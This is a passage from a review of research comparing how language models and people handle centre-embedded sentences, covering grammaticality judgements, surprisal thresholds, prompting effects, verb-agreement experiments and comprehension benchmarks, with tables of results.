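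Usage is a plausible explanation for why readers accepted "themselves", but these sentences can't establish it. One begins "The paranoid foreman who supervised the coal miners presumably saved themselves". Some readers may have accepted it because they linked "themselves" to the miners, as the research behind these items would suggest. Others may have tended to press the "correct" key whatever the sentence. With only ten people in the set, these explanations are hard to separate.

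### One cut-off for every sentence

In *Reply to Hu et al*, the original team (Leivada, Günther and Dentella, 2024) argued that Hu and colleagues had held people and models to different standards. People had judged single sentences, while the models only had to rank two versions of the same sentence. A person can tell that "Apple ate I an" is wrong without seeing the correct version.

They argued that if surprisal reveals what a model has learned about grammar, there should be a cut-off with grammatical sentences below it and ungrammatical ones above. They searched for the best cut-off in the data from the 2024 reanalysis. It classified 60% of sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003, about the same as when the models had answered in words. In a longer article, they repeated the search with 13 other models, using both these sentences and BLiMP. The best cut-offs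 classified between 55% and 61% of sentences correctly.

A single cut-off on total surprisal is an unfair test of grammatical knowledge, most obviously because of sentence length. At an average of 6 bits per word, a five-word sentence has a total surprisal of 30 bits and a twenty-word one has 120, so the cut-off will tend to separate short sentences from long ones.

No cut-off on raw probability could separate all the grammatical sentences of a language from the ungrammatical ones. Suppose a model gives some ungrammatical sentence a probability of one in a trillion. The probabilities of all sentences can't add up to more than 1, so at most a trillion sentences can be that probable. A grammar with no limit on sentence length allows infinitely many sentences, so nearly all of them must be less probable than the ungrammatical one. Hu and colleagues make this argument in their 2025 paper.

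They also explain why sentences of equal length overlap. In their account, a writer first has a message and then puts it into words, usually correctly but occasionally with an error. To a good approximation:

surprisal(grammatical sentence) ≈ surprisal(message)

surprisal(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ surprisal(message) + cost of the error

Suppose one message contributes 30 bits of surprisal to a sentence, another contributes 60, and a grammatical error adds 10. The grammatical sentences then have surprisals of 30 and 60 bits, and their ungrammatical partners 40 and 70. A model with these values ranks both pairs correctly, but even the best cut-off misclassifies one of the four sentences. In a real example, GPT-2 assigns lower surprisal to the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" than to "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about several moons.

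Judging single sentences by a model's scores still produces many mistakes after correcting for length and word frequency. Hu and colleagues tried five ways of scoring single sentences with GPT-2 and the much larger Llama-3-70B. They measured how often a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscored a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so guessing would give 50%. No method exceeded 75%. On pairs matched for meaning, the models were right about 80% of the time. Ignoring length and word frequency therefore explains only part of the raw cut-off's failure.

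Leivada and colleagues are also right that people can tell from a single sentence whether its meaning is odd or its grammar is wrong. The probability a model assigns to a sentence combines the two. A model would need some way to separate them to judge sentences as people do.

There is evidence that models have part of what this requires. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* trained a simple classifier to distinguish 50,000 ordinary sentences from copies damaged by inserting, deleting or shuffling words, using the model's internal activity alone. On standard grammar tests, the classifier separated grammatical from ungrammatical single sentences better than probability did. It was worse than probability at separating plausible from implausible sentences, so it was detecting more than general oddness.

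The classifier was trained only on English examples but worked to some extent in other languages. With Gemma-2-9b, it ranked a random grammatical Swedish sentence above an ungrammatical one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for probability. In the smallest model, its advantage over probability on Dutch was only one percentage point. The researchers also needed labelled examples to find this information, and their experiment doesn't show that a model uses it when asked for a judgement.

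### How the question affects the answer

To answer Dentella and colleagues' question, a model must have learned what "grammatically correct" means and how to turn its grammatical knowledge into a "yes" or "no". Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared models' answers to such questions with probabilities measured directly. The answers were generally worse, and they became less consistent with the probabilities as the question moved further from next-word prediction. Hu and Levy concluded that a wrong answer to a prompt is not conclusive evidence that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge.

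Dentella and colleagues reply that linguists have put such questions to people for decades, and that if models resemble people, a method that works for people should work for models. Nobody can read sentence probabilities out of a human brain, so researchers can't use them to compare people with models. Millière and Rathkopf, by contrast, describe the risk that researchers apply human standards to models without justifying them. Probabilities can show that a model has learned a contrast, while prompts can show whether it reports that contrast when asked. Much of the disagreement disappears once these claims are separated. The 2023 experiment is good evidence that three early models reported the contrast badly.

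Even that result depended partly on the instructions. People had to press C for "correct" or N for "not correct", while the models could give any reply. When Hu and colleagues gave four models the same instructions as people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in all but text-davinci-002. Both davinci models still scored near chance, but GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 scored higher than people.

Leivada and colleagues objected that Hu and colleagues had left out the davinci models' replies that were neither C nor N, including a sentence about a lesson on the Civil War. If those replies count as errors, people beat both davinci models. They also objected that the test sentences had been online for months before the new test, so GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 might have seen them in training.

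They added that a model which beats people is therefore not behaving like people. This is a fair criticism of the claim that the models' abilities are "human-like", but not of the claim that they have learned the rules. The two claims conflict on the missing-verb sentences, because a model can reach a perfect score only by rejecting sentences that many people accept. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) reports Oh and Linzen's explanation that models now surpass people on most linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to a large amount of earlier text. A reader with the same access would have no reason to forget a verb.

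A prompt can also determine whose judgements a model gives. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements as well as humans* (2025) reports that GPT-4o's answers matched those of ordinary speakers well. When the researchers asked how professional linguists would judge the sentences, its answers moved towards the linguists' labels. Testing only one prompt would have missed one of these abilities.

Asking a model to reason first can introduce a different problem. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) describes how models comparing two sentences typically start by paraphrasing or translating them, and often lose the feature that makes one ungrammatical. A person makes the same mistake by silently correcting a sentence and then judging the corrected version.

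Prompts work well in some cases. *Grammaticality Judgments in Humans and Language Models* (Johnsen, 2025) asked models including GPT-4 and LLaMA-3 to rate the acceptability of sentences. One of the two constructions tested was the yes-or-no question, which English forms by moving the main clause's auxiliary to the front. "Is the boy who is tall happy?" is correct, while "Is the boy who tall is happy?" moves the wrong "is". The models reliably distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical questions, which they could not have done with a rule that always moves the first auxiliary.

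### Larger and later models

In *Language in vivo vs. in silico* (2024), Dentella, Günther and Leivada next asked whether larger models would do better. They compared Google's Bard with two versions of ChatGPT on four of the original phenomena, including centre-embedding. The largest model, ChatGPT-4, answered 80.3% of the questions correctly, while people had scored 76.1%.

ChatGPT-4's lead came from the grammatical sentences, where it scored 93.5%. Its overall score implies that it judged about 67% of the ungrammatical ones correctly, which is worse than people did. It also changed its answer between repetitions more often than people did, 12.5% of the time compared with 9.6%. Dentella and colleagues concluded that making models larger had not made them sensitive to grammaticality in the way people are.

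That conclusion relies heavily on a small difference. When the researchers counted only the more frequent answer to each sentence, ChatGPT-4 and people did not differ reliably. The ungrammatical items still included the missing verbs and singular "themselves", so some of the model's errors may be answers that many speakers would give. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of model size, because the models also differed in their training. Bard, the smallest, did about as well as ChatGPT-3.5.

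In *Evaluating the Linguistic Competence of Large Language Models*, Wang (2025) tested centre-embedding in isolation, comparing native speakers' judgements with surprisal in GPT-2 and Gemma 2. Both models gave different surprisals to grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, but neither reproduced the sharp division in people's judgements. Wang suggests that models confuse rare structures with ungrammatical ones.

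Rarity necessarily raises a sentence's surprisal. But surprisal is continuous, so it can't divide sentences sharply until something converts it into a judgement, and Wang's comparison includes that step only for people. His speakers' firm judgements also contrast with the 47.1% in the earlier experiment. Results for ungrammatical centre-embedded sentences depend heavily on how the experimenter makes them ungrammatical.

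The most recent system in this series of tests is o3-mini, an OpenAI model from early 2025 that works through a problem before answering. Murphy, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Principles of Linguistic Structure Are Not Represented by ChatGPT*, ran it at its highest reasoning setting. It accepted "The doctor the nurse the hospital had hired met John", which lacks a verb for the nurse. When asked to draw the sentence's structure, it added a second "met". It also accepted "Fewer athletes have been to Beijing than I have".

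Murphy and colleagues treat these answers as failures of syntax. They are failures under the rule standard, but both sentences belong to types that people are known to accept. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that they had no human scores for comparison.

The model's errors on another of their tests are harder to explain as human errors. "Dogs dogs dog dog dogs" is a level 1 sentence in which "dog" is also a verb meaning "follow", so it means that dogs that other dogs follow also follow dogs. The model correctly accepted it. Murphy and colleagues then replaced "dog" with an invented word, "glart", and added one or more copies of "glarts" to the end. The model accepted those versions too, and for the longest one it drew a structure with more copies of "glart" than the string contained. Few people could judge such a string in five seconds, but someone with a pencil could count the nouns and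 verbs.

On a list of 16 other sentences, o3-mini showed the reverse of the old bias. It rejected all 11 ungrammatical sentences, but also three of the five that Murphy and colleagues considered grammatical. One of these was "Jimmy expected himself to win Saul", which makes sense only if Saul is a prize, such as a pet or a painting. Many speakers would probably reject it too. The model got 13 of the 16 right, but 16 sentences are too few to support the paper's title. OpenAI and its competitors have since released much stronger models.

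### Asking for the structure

A model's "yes" when asked whether a sentence is grammatical reveals little about how it understood the sentence. In *Large linguistic models*, Beguš, Dabkowski and Rhodes (2023) asked models to analyse sentences instead, and in a 2025 version of the paper they included o1, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model. They gave four models 30 newly written sentences that contain recursion, a phrase inside another phrase of the same type. Each model had to identify the recursion, draw a tree diagram and add another layer of recursion to the sentence. Three graduate students in linguistics marked the answers, and the majority decided each mark.

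o1 drew 87% of the trees correctly, compared with about 36% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. The other models did much better at naming the type of recursion and adding a layer, so they could often continue a pattern that they couldn't diagram. Nearly every answer to the opening question, whether the sentence was recursive at all, was correct. That says little, because a model biased towards "yes" would also do well when every sentence contains recursion.

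One item was the level 2 sentence "The worldview that the prose Nietzsche wrote expressed was unprecedented". o1 drew its structure correctly and then extended the subject to "The worldview that the prose that the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote expressed". The result is a correct level 3 sentence with four nouns and four verbs, but now the philosopher Nietzsche admired wrote the prose instead of Nietzsche himself.

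Beguš and colleagues argue that centre-embedded sentences are so rare that a model can hardly have learned to handle them by imitation. Their test sentences were new, which rules out simple copying. But linguistics textbooks and articles contain many centre-embedded examples with diagrams, and the researchers accept that the models must have learned the diagram notation from such texts. Only some of the 30 test sentences were centre-embedded, so the 87% does not measure performance on centre-embedding alone.

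Murphy and colleagues present their result with o3-mini as evidence against this optimistic view of o1. The two tests conflict less than they seem to, because o1 received a complete sentence and o3-mini received one missing a verb. A model could analyse the first correctly and still treat the second as complete, as people often do. Giving the same model both versions of each sentence, and asking for a diagram each time, would show whether it detects the missing verb.

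## Choosing the right verb in nested clauses

A model can accept a nested sentence without matching each verb to its subject. Agreement tests the matching directly, because an English present-tense verb changes form with the number of its subject. In "The actors that the boy near the daughters interrupts are famous", the boy does the interrupting, so the verb must be singular. An experimenter gives the model the words through "daughters" and checks whether "interrupts" gets a higher probability than "interrupt".

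The sentence has only one nested clause, which makes it level 1, but three nouns come before the first verb. "The actors" is the outer noun, "the boy" is the inner noun, and "the daughters" is a distractor, the subject of neither verb. Each noun can be singular or plural, which gives eight patterns. A system that guesses is right half the time, so a score well below half means the system is biased toward the wrong verb.

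English language models have the most trouble with the pattern in the example: plural, singular, plural. The distractor right before the verb has the wrong number, and so does the outer noun, whose own verb comes later. The wrong form, "interrupt", is also more common than "interrupts" because it is the bare form, used after "I", "you" and "to" as well as after plural nouns. In the reverse pattern (singular, plural, singular), the other two nouns also have the wrong number, but the correct verb form is the more common one.

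### A network that could hold one number

Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues (2020), in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans*, began with a recurrent network, the word-by-word type that Christiansen and Chater had used, trained on 80 million words of Italian Wikipedia. They switched off each of its 1,300 units in turn to see which affected agreement, then trained 19 more networks and repeated the test. Very few units mattered, and on sentences with a plural subject and a singular distractor, switching off the two most important was enough, on average, to reduce a network's accuracy to chance.

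In the original network, the most important unit stored the main subject's number until the main verb arrived. Other units also recorded number, but each new noun overwrote it. Lakretz and colleagues therefore predicted that the network would succeed on the outer verb and fail on the inner one, even though the inner verb is closer to its subject. The outer noun would occupy the long-range unit, so the network would have nowhere to keep the inner noun's number while it read the distractor.

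When the outer and inner nouns differed in number, the network scored below chance on the inner verb, usually choosing the form that matched the outer noun. It scored above chance when there was no distractor between the inner noun and its verb.

Lakretz and colleagues then tested 61 Italian-speaking psychology students. Each saw 540 sentences over two sessions, at two words per second, and pressed a key on noticing a mistake. A third of the sentences contained a verb with the wrong number. Each session started with 40 training trials, and the students got feedback after every sentence. Like the network, they missed more errors on the inner verb than on the outer one. Distance from the subject alone would not predict this. In the hardest sentences, the students stayed above chance on the inner verb, though only just (p = 0.028), while the network did not.

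### Three extra words

Most current language models are transformers, which can consult every earlier word directly instead of relying on one running record, so they should not run short of storage. Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2022), in *Can Transformers Process Recursive Nested Constructions, Like Humans?*, tested four sizes of GPT-2, including the largest, GPT-2 XL, on English sentences. The models made almost no errors on the inner verb in sentences like "The keys that the man holds are…". Other sentences had three more words after the inner noun, as in "the man near the cabinet". When the three nouns in these sentences were plural, singular and plural, in that order, all four models fell below chance on the inner verb, but they stayed above chance on the outer verb.

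Lakretz and colleagues concluded that syntactic processing is more brittle in transformers than in people. The results for GPT-2 are weaker evidence for this than they look. A model that confuses the two subjects should also fail on the singular-plural-singular pattern, but GPT-2 stayed above chance there, so a preference for plural verbs could account for part of its failure. Two RoBERTa models, which fill in missing words, did fall below chance on both patterns. But none of the models were given instructions or examples, while the Italian students had practised and received feedback.

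### Adding two example sentences

In 2024, Lampinen gave the same English task to Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind transformer with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and to a version with 7 billion. Some prompts had no examples (zero-shot), and others began with two or eight correct sentences. One pair of examples was "The computer that the children build is fancy" and "The chairs that the professor buys are uncomfortable". The examples shared no nouns or verbs with the test sentences, and none had the full plural-singular-plural pattern. Lampinen wrote three sets of two examples and three sets of eight to check that the results didn't depend on the wording.

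The table shows the percentage of errors on the inner verb. The column for people comes from Lampinen's reanalysis of the Italian data and covers only the first violation of each type that people encountered after training.

| Outer, inner, distractor | People, first encounter | Chinchilla 70B, no examples | Two examples | Eight examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| singular, singular, singular | 14.5 | 25.3 | 4.2 | 4.4 |
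| singular, singular, plural | 32.7 | 72.0 | 7.6 | 8.0 |
| plural, singular, singular | 61.8 | 40.8 | 5.9 | 6.2 |
| plural, singular, plural | 53.7 | 91.8 | 19.2 | 15.8 |
| singular, plural, singular | 27.3 | 14.9 | 11.8 | 3.6 |
| singular, plural, plural | 40.0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| plural, plural, singular | 20.0 | 8.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| plural, plural, plural | 10.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With two examples, Chinchilla made fewer errors than people in every pattern, even when compared with the students' scores over the whole experiment. With eight examples, its error rate in the detailed results was under 10% in seven of the eight patterns and 15.8% in the hardest, although Lampinen reports in the summary that all eight were under 10%. The smaller model's error rate on the hardest pattern was 24.6% with two examples and 21.6% with eight, also lower than the human rates.

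In the zero-shot column, Chinchilla chose the plural verb a quarter of the time even when all three nouns were singular, so a plural noun can't have caused those errors. The error rate rose to 41% when only the outer noun was plural, 72% when only the distractor was plural, and 92% when both were. Chinchilla thus generally favoured plural verbs and was strongly influenced by the nearest noun.

Smaller models go through both of these as stages of learning. In *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics*, Michaelov and Arnett (2025) tested the Pythia models, a family of open transformers, throughout training on simpler sentences such as "The athletes near the bike know". The models first preferred whichever verb form was more frequent, regardless of the subject. They then matched the verb to the noun just before it, and only later improved on every pattern.

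### What the examples changed

Two example sentences can't teach a model English agreement, so Chinchilla must have learned most of what it needed in training. Lampinen thinks the examples mainly indicate what kind of text should follow. Internet text includes jokes, hurried comments and bad grammar, so a model trained to continue all of it won't necessarily treat a bare fragment as careful prose.

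Eight examples without any nesting, such as "The scientist researches what the teachers see", also brought errors on the hardest pattern well below the human rate, which supports this explanation. Instructions helped less. Asking for careful completions "with correct grammar" changed little. Presenting the sentences as Noam Chomsky's examples of difficult grammatical sentences reduced errors in all patterns, but Chinchilla still performed below chance on the hardest.

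The examples also affected which verb form Chinchilla favoured. When Lampinen shuffled the sets, one ended up with mostly singular outer nouns and plural inner nouns, and errors rose on sentences with the opposite arrangement. On the outer verb, going from no examples to eight raised errors from 3.7% to 21.3% for the plural-singular-plural pattern, where the verb should be plural, and lowered them from 76.4% to 8.8% where the outer noun was singular and the other two plural. Part of the gain from prompting therefore came from weakening the preference for plurals, but not all of it, because errors on the inner verb fell even in patterns where the plural was correct.

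### Deeper sentences and the training data

Lampinen then made the task harder in two ways, keeping the eight examples. The first added a plural noun and another clause at the front, giving level 2 sentences such as "The people whom the actors that the boy near the daughters interrupts know are famous". This raised errors on the inner verb in the hardest pattern from 15.8% to 38.7%. The second instead added two more plural distractors before the verb, as in "by the bushes in the woods", and raised those errors only to 19.5%.

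Extra depth increased errors more than extra distance did, so Lampinen argued that the model was not relying mainly on nearby words. The hardest pattern is a poor test of this claim because it already has a plural noun beside the verb, and adding two more doesn't change the cue. The plural-singular-singular pattern is a better test because the additions changed the nearest noun from singular to plural. Errors on that pattern rose from 6.2% to 12.6%, so the nearest noun still had some influence, though far less than when the model was given no examples.

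The 38.7% error rate on level 2 is lower than people's error rate on the easier level 1. This isn't a direct comparison, because people were not tested on level 2.

If Chinchilla's training data had included the test sentences, its success would be little evidence of syntactic ability. DeepMind collected the training text in 2020, before the test sentences were public, and Lampinen searched the web portion and found none of them. A looser search, for any sentence shaped like "The … that the … near the …" followed by two more words, found 181 matches. Lampinen read 50 of these. All had a singular first noun, and at least seven contained clear grammatical errors. Forty started with "The fact that", where meaning often shows which noun goes with the verb because, for example, a fact can't interrupt anyone. A search for the level 2 pattern found no matches.

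These searches would miss a sentence that opened with "a" or put an adjective before a noun, so Chinchilla had probably seen some similar structures. But they make it unlikely that Chinchilla was copying. They also suggest another reason for its zero-shot errors, which is that people write few sentences of this shape and often get the grammar wrong when they do.

### People on the first encounter

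Fifty-five students completed the Italian experiment. The first time they saw a wrong inner verb in the plural-singular-plural pattern, they missed it 53.7% of the time, so Lampinen doubts that they were better than chance at first. Each student saw that violation only five times. Errors seemed to decline, but the trend was not statistically significant (p = 0.063), so the experiment doesn't establish that students learned the task during it.

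The first-encounter figure is also hard to interpret. With about 55 answers, the true rate could lie anywhere from roughly 40% to 67%. More seriously, 50% isn't the chance level for this task. The model had to choose one of two verbs, whereas people had to report a mistake if they saw one, so someone who reported nothing would miss every violation. If people wrongly reported mistakes in 20% of correct sentences (an invented figure), catching 46% of the real ones would be much better than guessing. The same problem affects the original claim that people were slightly above chance.

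In Lampinen's figures, averaged over the patterns in the table, people missed 46% of violations when the outer and inner nouns differed in number and 20% when they matched. Whether the distractor matched the inner noun made almost no difference (33% against 32%). For Chinchilla without examples, the distractor mattered most, with errors averaging 47% when it differed from the inner noun and 17% when it matched. The outer noun had a smaller effect (37% against 26%). People were mixing up the two subjects, while Chinchilla was mostly following the nearest noun. The Italian recurrent network's errors followed the outer noun, which made them more like people's, although the network is the weaker model.

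Other transformers match people only partly. *Diverging Transformer Predictions for Human Sentence Processing* (2026) examined the verb inside a relative clause, with the outer noun as the distractor. Most of the models reproduced the main human effect, in which a wrong verb seems more acceptable when the distractor matches it in number. But they also predicted many effects that theories of human processing do not. For example, nearly all of them predicted that a mismatched outer noun would make some correct sentences easier, while theory predicts that it makes them harder.

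### How fair is the comparison?

The people were tested in Italian and Chinchilla was tested in English, and the two languages mark number on verbs differently. In English the singular verb has the added ending and models tend to choose the plural, but the Italian networks tended to choose the singular. The hardest pattern in one language therefore needn't be the hardest in the other, and on first encounter the Italians did worst on plural-singular-singular. Lakretz and colleagues tested two Italian transformers, but these did so badly on simpler nested sentences that they were probably undertrained.

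The tasks differed too. People could respond at any point up to the end of the sentence, so they could use later words, while the model had to choose before seeing the verb. But people had to spot a wrong verb among several other kinds of mistake, at a fixed speed. The model only had to compare two forms of the same word, which seems much easier. These differences make Chinchilla's lead over people hard to interpret. Its improvement with two examples is straightforward to interpret because the sentences and scoring stayed the same, and that improvement refutes the claim that transformers can't do the task.

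Choosing the right verb also doesn't show that a model understands the sentence. A model could choose "interrupts" without working out whom the boy interrupts, and *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* reports that models answer fewer comprehension questions correctly as nesting deepens.

### Inside later models

All these agreement scores come from models released before 2025. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and Chinchilla from 2022, and both are far weaker than current systems. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, a review from June 2026, still draws on Lampinen's experiments to conclude that models outperform people on agreement. More recent studies have mostly examined how models keep track of subjects and verbs.

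*Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to read sentence structure from a model's internal activity. In centre-embedded sentences, the probes identified the deeper subject-verb pairs more accurately than the outer ones, apparently because the subject and verb are closer together in the deeper pairs. This fits the near-perfect scores on "the man holds", but fits less well with GPT-2's results on the longer sentences, where the distant outer verb was easier than the inner one. Both findings can be right, since a model may not use the information that a probe finds.

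Researchers have to interfere with a model to find out what it does use. Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, using a Pythia model of about one billion parameters. They traced most of its agreement behaviour to 18 neurons and one attention head, a component that copies information from earlier words to the current position. Ten of the neurons respond strongly to plural subjects. The head carries that signal to where the verb is due, and the other eight neurons adjust the probabilities of the verb forms.

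Yao and colleagues found the circuit using sentences such as "The keys to the cabinet are", but it also worked when a relative clause separated the subject from its verb. Replacing the circuit's activity in those sentences with its average reduced the model's preference for the correct verb by 76%. The fully trained model still failed on about 5% of the simpler pairs, all of which had a distractor of the opposite number.

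Unlike the Italian network, where a single unit had to hold the outer noun's number until its verb arrived, the Pythia model keeps the number with the noun until the head retrieves it, so storing one subject needn't displace another. A transformer's errors may instead come from retrieving the wrong noun, which is also how some memory theories explain human errors. Yao and colleagues tested the verb after the relative clause but not the one inside it, so it is unknown whether the same head can retrieve the number of both subjects in a nested sentence.

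## Comprehension questions put to people and models

Comprehension questions directly test whether a model has worked out who did what to whom, which verb choice does not show. The experimenter shows the model the whole sentence, asks about it, and can put the same question to people.

### Nested sentences without clues from meaning

Hardt built sentences from a short list of words whose meanings don't help to pair nouns with verbs, since a driver can see a student as easily as a student can see a driver. One of his level 2 sentences was "The teacher the student the driver saw hit is happy". The question "Who saw who?" tests the innermost clause, and the model had to answer in exactly the form "the driver saw the student". In December 2024 he tested four models on 200 sentences from each level, with either no examples or five solved examples from the same level. The table gives the percentage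 of correct answers for three of them.

| Model | Examples | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | none | 100 | 50 | 38.5 | 19.5 |
| GPT-4 | five | 100 | 100 | 90 | 84.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | none | 54.5 | 35.5 | 11 | 4.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | five | 100 | 88.5 | 58 | 31.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | none | 84.5 | 64 | 53.5 | 45.5 |
| Llama-3-70B | five | 76 | 46.5 | 21 | 9.5 |

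Examples greatly improved GPT-4's scores but lowered those of Llama-3-70B, which had beaten GPT-4 on levels 2 to 4 without them. The fourth model, Llama-3-8B, scored 0.5% at level 1, where guessing which of the two nouns did the seeing would give 50%, so it must have been failing to produce the exact wording. GPT-4 scored 100% at level 1 without examples, so it didn't have that problem. Hardt classified 30 of the errors GPT-4 made without examples at levels 2 to 4, and 28 had the right subject but the wrong object, such as an answer that correctly said the driver did the seeing but was wrong about whom the driver saw.

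A model could answer this question without analysing the sentence, because at every level the noun just before the first verb is its subject and the noun before that is its object. Hardt therefore also asked about the second verb. To answer "Who hit who?" correctly ("the student hit the teacher"), the model has to skip both "saw" and "the driver". On this question, GPT-4 scored 16.5% at level 2 and close to zero at levels 3 and 4 without examples. With 25 examples, it scored 99.5%, 100% and 84% at the same levels.

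Every noun phrase in that test was two words long, so a model could still have counted back a fixed number of words. Hardt prevented this by mixing longer phrases, such as "the happy teacher", with short ones like "the driver". With 15 examples, GPT-4 scored 95% at level 2, 100% at level 3 and 63.5% at level 4.

These checks rule out that GPT-4 counted words to find the answers, but it could still have counted nouns. If the examples asked about the same verb as the test question, the correct answer always had the second-last noun acting on the third-last. GPT-4 could have copied that pattern without identifying any clauses. A prompt that mixed questions about different verbs would be a harder test, because no fixed pair of noun positions would always give the right answer.

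Hardt suggests that GPT-4 may be approaching "pure competence", the behaviour of a speaker who knows the rules and is not limited by memory, though he calls his evidence "far from conclusive". He thinks the examples help the model understand the task, much as Lampinen argued for verb agreement. This explains the jump from no examples to five better than the later scores. On the second verb at level 4, GPT-4 scored 41% after five examples, 84% after 25 and 69% after 30. Five examples should be enough to explain what the question means, so the later gain looks more like the model learning a procedure, though not a stable one.

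For his last test, Hardt removed a verb from half of the sentences, as in "The teacher the student the driver saw is happy", and asked GPT-4 which ones were grammatical. With either no examples or five, it scored between 40% and 53%, about what guessing would give. With ten, it scored 83.5% at level 2, 66.5% at level 3 and 59% at level 4. Hardt considers this notably better than the performance of people, who often fail to notice the missing verb.

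However, the length of a sentence was a clue to whether it was complete. A complete level 2 sentence had ten words if it ended in "is happy" or "is glad" and nine if it ended in "left". An incomplete one had nine or eight. If the three endings were equally common, a rule that accepted only ten-word sentences would be right 83% of the time, and the equivalent rule would do as well at levels 3 and 4. GPT-4 may not have used such a rule, but it could have achieved its scores with nothing more sophisticated.

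### Plausible and implausible sentences

*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (October 2025) compares sentences in which meaning helps the reader with sentences in which it misleads. Sangmitra Madhusudan, Kaige Chen and Ali Emami created CenterBench, a set of 360 centre-embedded sentences with 30 plausible and 30 implausible ones at each level from 1 to 6. One plausible sentence is "The bicycle that the car that the truck hit bumped fell over", and an implausible one at the same level is "The bicycle that the airplane that the train pedaled past whistled at taxied". To write the implausible sentences, they listed typical verbs for each noun and then gave every noun a verb from its neighbour's list.

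CenterBench has six questions about each person, animal or thing in a sentence, for a total of 9,720. Easy questions ask what someone did or who acted on them. Medium questions ask how many entities the sentence mentions, or what "the entity that was startled" did. Hard questions ask which events led to an action and what resulted from it.

The researchers tested DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Average accuracy fell from about 80% at nesting level 1 to between 24% and 52% at level 6, depending on the model. Plausibility hardly mattered at levels 1 and 2. From level 3 on, the models did better on plausible sentences than on implausible ones, and the gap grew to over 9 percentage points at level 6. The researchers conclude that as nesting deepens, models rely less on structure and more on which nouns and verbs usually go together.

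Nearly all of the widening gap for Claude comes from the easy questions. The table gives the percentage of easy questions Claude answered correctly, first in its ordinary mode and then in its reasoning mode, where it writes out its working before answering.

| Level | Plausible | Implausible | Plausible, reasoning | Implausible, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.2 | 95.4 | 100 | 99.2 |
| 2 | 88.4 | 81.8 | 99.5 | 93.4 |
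| 3 | 84.1 | 66.9 | 97.9 | 93.4 |
| 4 | 87.0 | 53.0 | 97.4 | 93.4 |
| 5 | 83.9 | 51.0 | 99.5 | 93.1 |
| 6 | 80.9 | 43.0 | 94.6 | 91.9 |

Without reasoning, Claude's gap between plausible and implausible sentences on easy questions grows from 4 points to 38 at level 6. On medium and hard questions, the gap at that level is under 3 points. Easy questions test most directly who did what, so this is good evidence that Claude was using plausibility to pair nouns with verbs. With reasoning, the gap at level 6 shrinks to 3 points, so Claude could analyse these sentences when it took more steps. DeepSeek and Gemini also improved with reasoning, but more on plausible sentences than on implausible ones.

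Part of the gap may come from vocabulary. The paired sentences have the same structure but different verbs, and the implausible ones use many rare or long verbs, such as "lane-split past" and "blared the siren at". In "pedaled past whistled at taxied", a reader has to work out where each verb ends before matching it to a noun. The researchers reply that familiar word combinations are part of what makes a sentence plausible. Swapping the nouns within a sentence would still have been a cleaner test, because both versions would use the same words, as in "The cat that the dog chased meowed" and "The dog that the cat chased meowed".

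The hard questions are a poor measure of syntax. At level 1, Claude correctly answered 99% of the easy questions about plausible sentences but only 45% of the hard questions about the same sentences. For "The dog that the mailman startled barked", the answer key gives "none" as the consequence of the dog's involvement and "the dog barked" as the consequence of the mailman's. But a careful reader could answer that the dog's involvement led to barking, or that the mailman's involvement startled the dog.

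On these consequence questions, the three models averaged 15% on plausible sentences and 20% on implausible ones. The researchers argue that familiar associations led the models away from the actual chain of events. That could explain why the models scored lower on the plausible sentences, but the answer key is a simpler explanation for why both scores are so low.

The researchers also read what the models wrote in reasoning mode. In one sentence, where the correct verb for a bicycle was "orbited", Gemini chose "cycled around" because that is what bicycles do. In another, a teacher had read a mailman his rights. Gemini answered that nobody had, while Claude named the teacher after 601 tokens (words or pieces of words) and DeepSeek after 3,498. Reasoning sometimes did harm. Claude and DeepSeek correctly counted four entities in a sentence, then began to doubt whether one of the four qualified.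 Claude's accuracy on medium questions about implausible level 1 sentences fell from 95% to 82.5% when it reasoned. These are selected cases, so they show how the models can fail but not how common each failure is, and the written reasoning may leave out some of what determined the answer.

To compare models with people, the researchers recruited 24 volunteers. Each read one sentence from levels 1 to 4 and answered six questions about it. On plausible sentences, accuracy was 83%, 67%, 39% and 72% at the four levels. Plausibility helped at levels 2 and 4 and hurt at level 3. The researchers contrast this irregular pattern with the models' steady decline.

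The irregularity may reflect the small sample. Each level had only one plausible sentence, and three people each answered six questions about it, so 39% is 7 correct answers out of 18 and 72% is 13. One unusually confusing sentence at level 3 could have produced the whole dip. Larkin and Burns, with 60 trials per person, also found that plausibility reliably helped people at only one level. But this pilot is too small to show that people use meaning differently from models.

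### Garden paths and the control sentences

Both studies by Amouyal and colleagues included garden-path sentences, though the first covered only the object-or-subject type. In that study, people correctly answered 95.4% of simple questions, such as "Did the deer run into the woods?", and 37% of questions about the misreading, such as "Did the man hunt the deer?" The best model, OpenAI's o1-preview, scored 78% on questions about the misreading, although models saw the sentence and the question together. Like people, many models did worse on the garden-path order than on the reversed order, and worse when the noun was a plausible object of the verb.

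Amouyal and colleagues checked the models' answers with two other tasks. In one, they asked the models to split each sentence into two, so that "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods" should become "The man hunted. The deer ran into the woods." Almost every model did this correctly for over 90% of the reversed sentences, and all of them did worse on the garden-path versions. A model that gave the right answer a higher probability in the question task was also more likely to split the sentence correctly.

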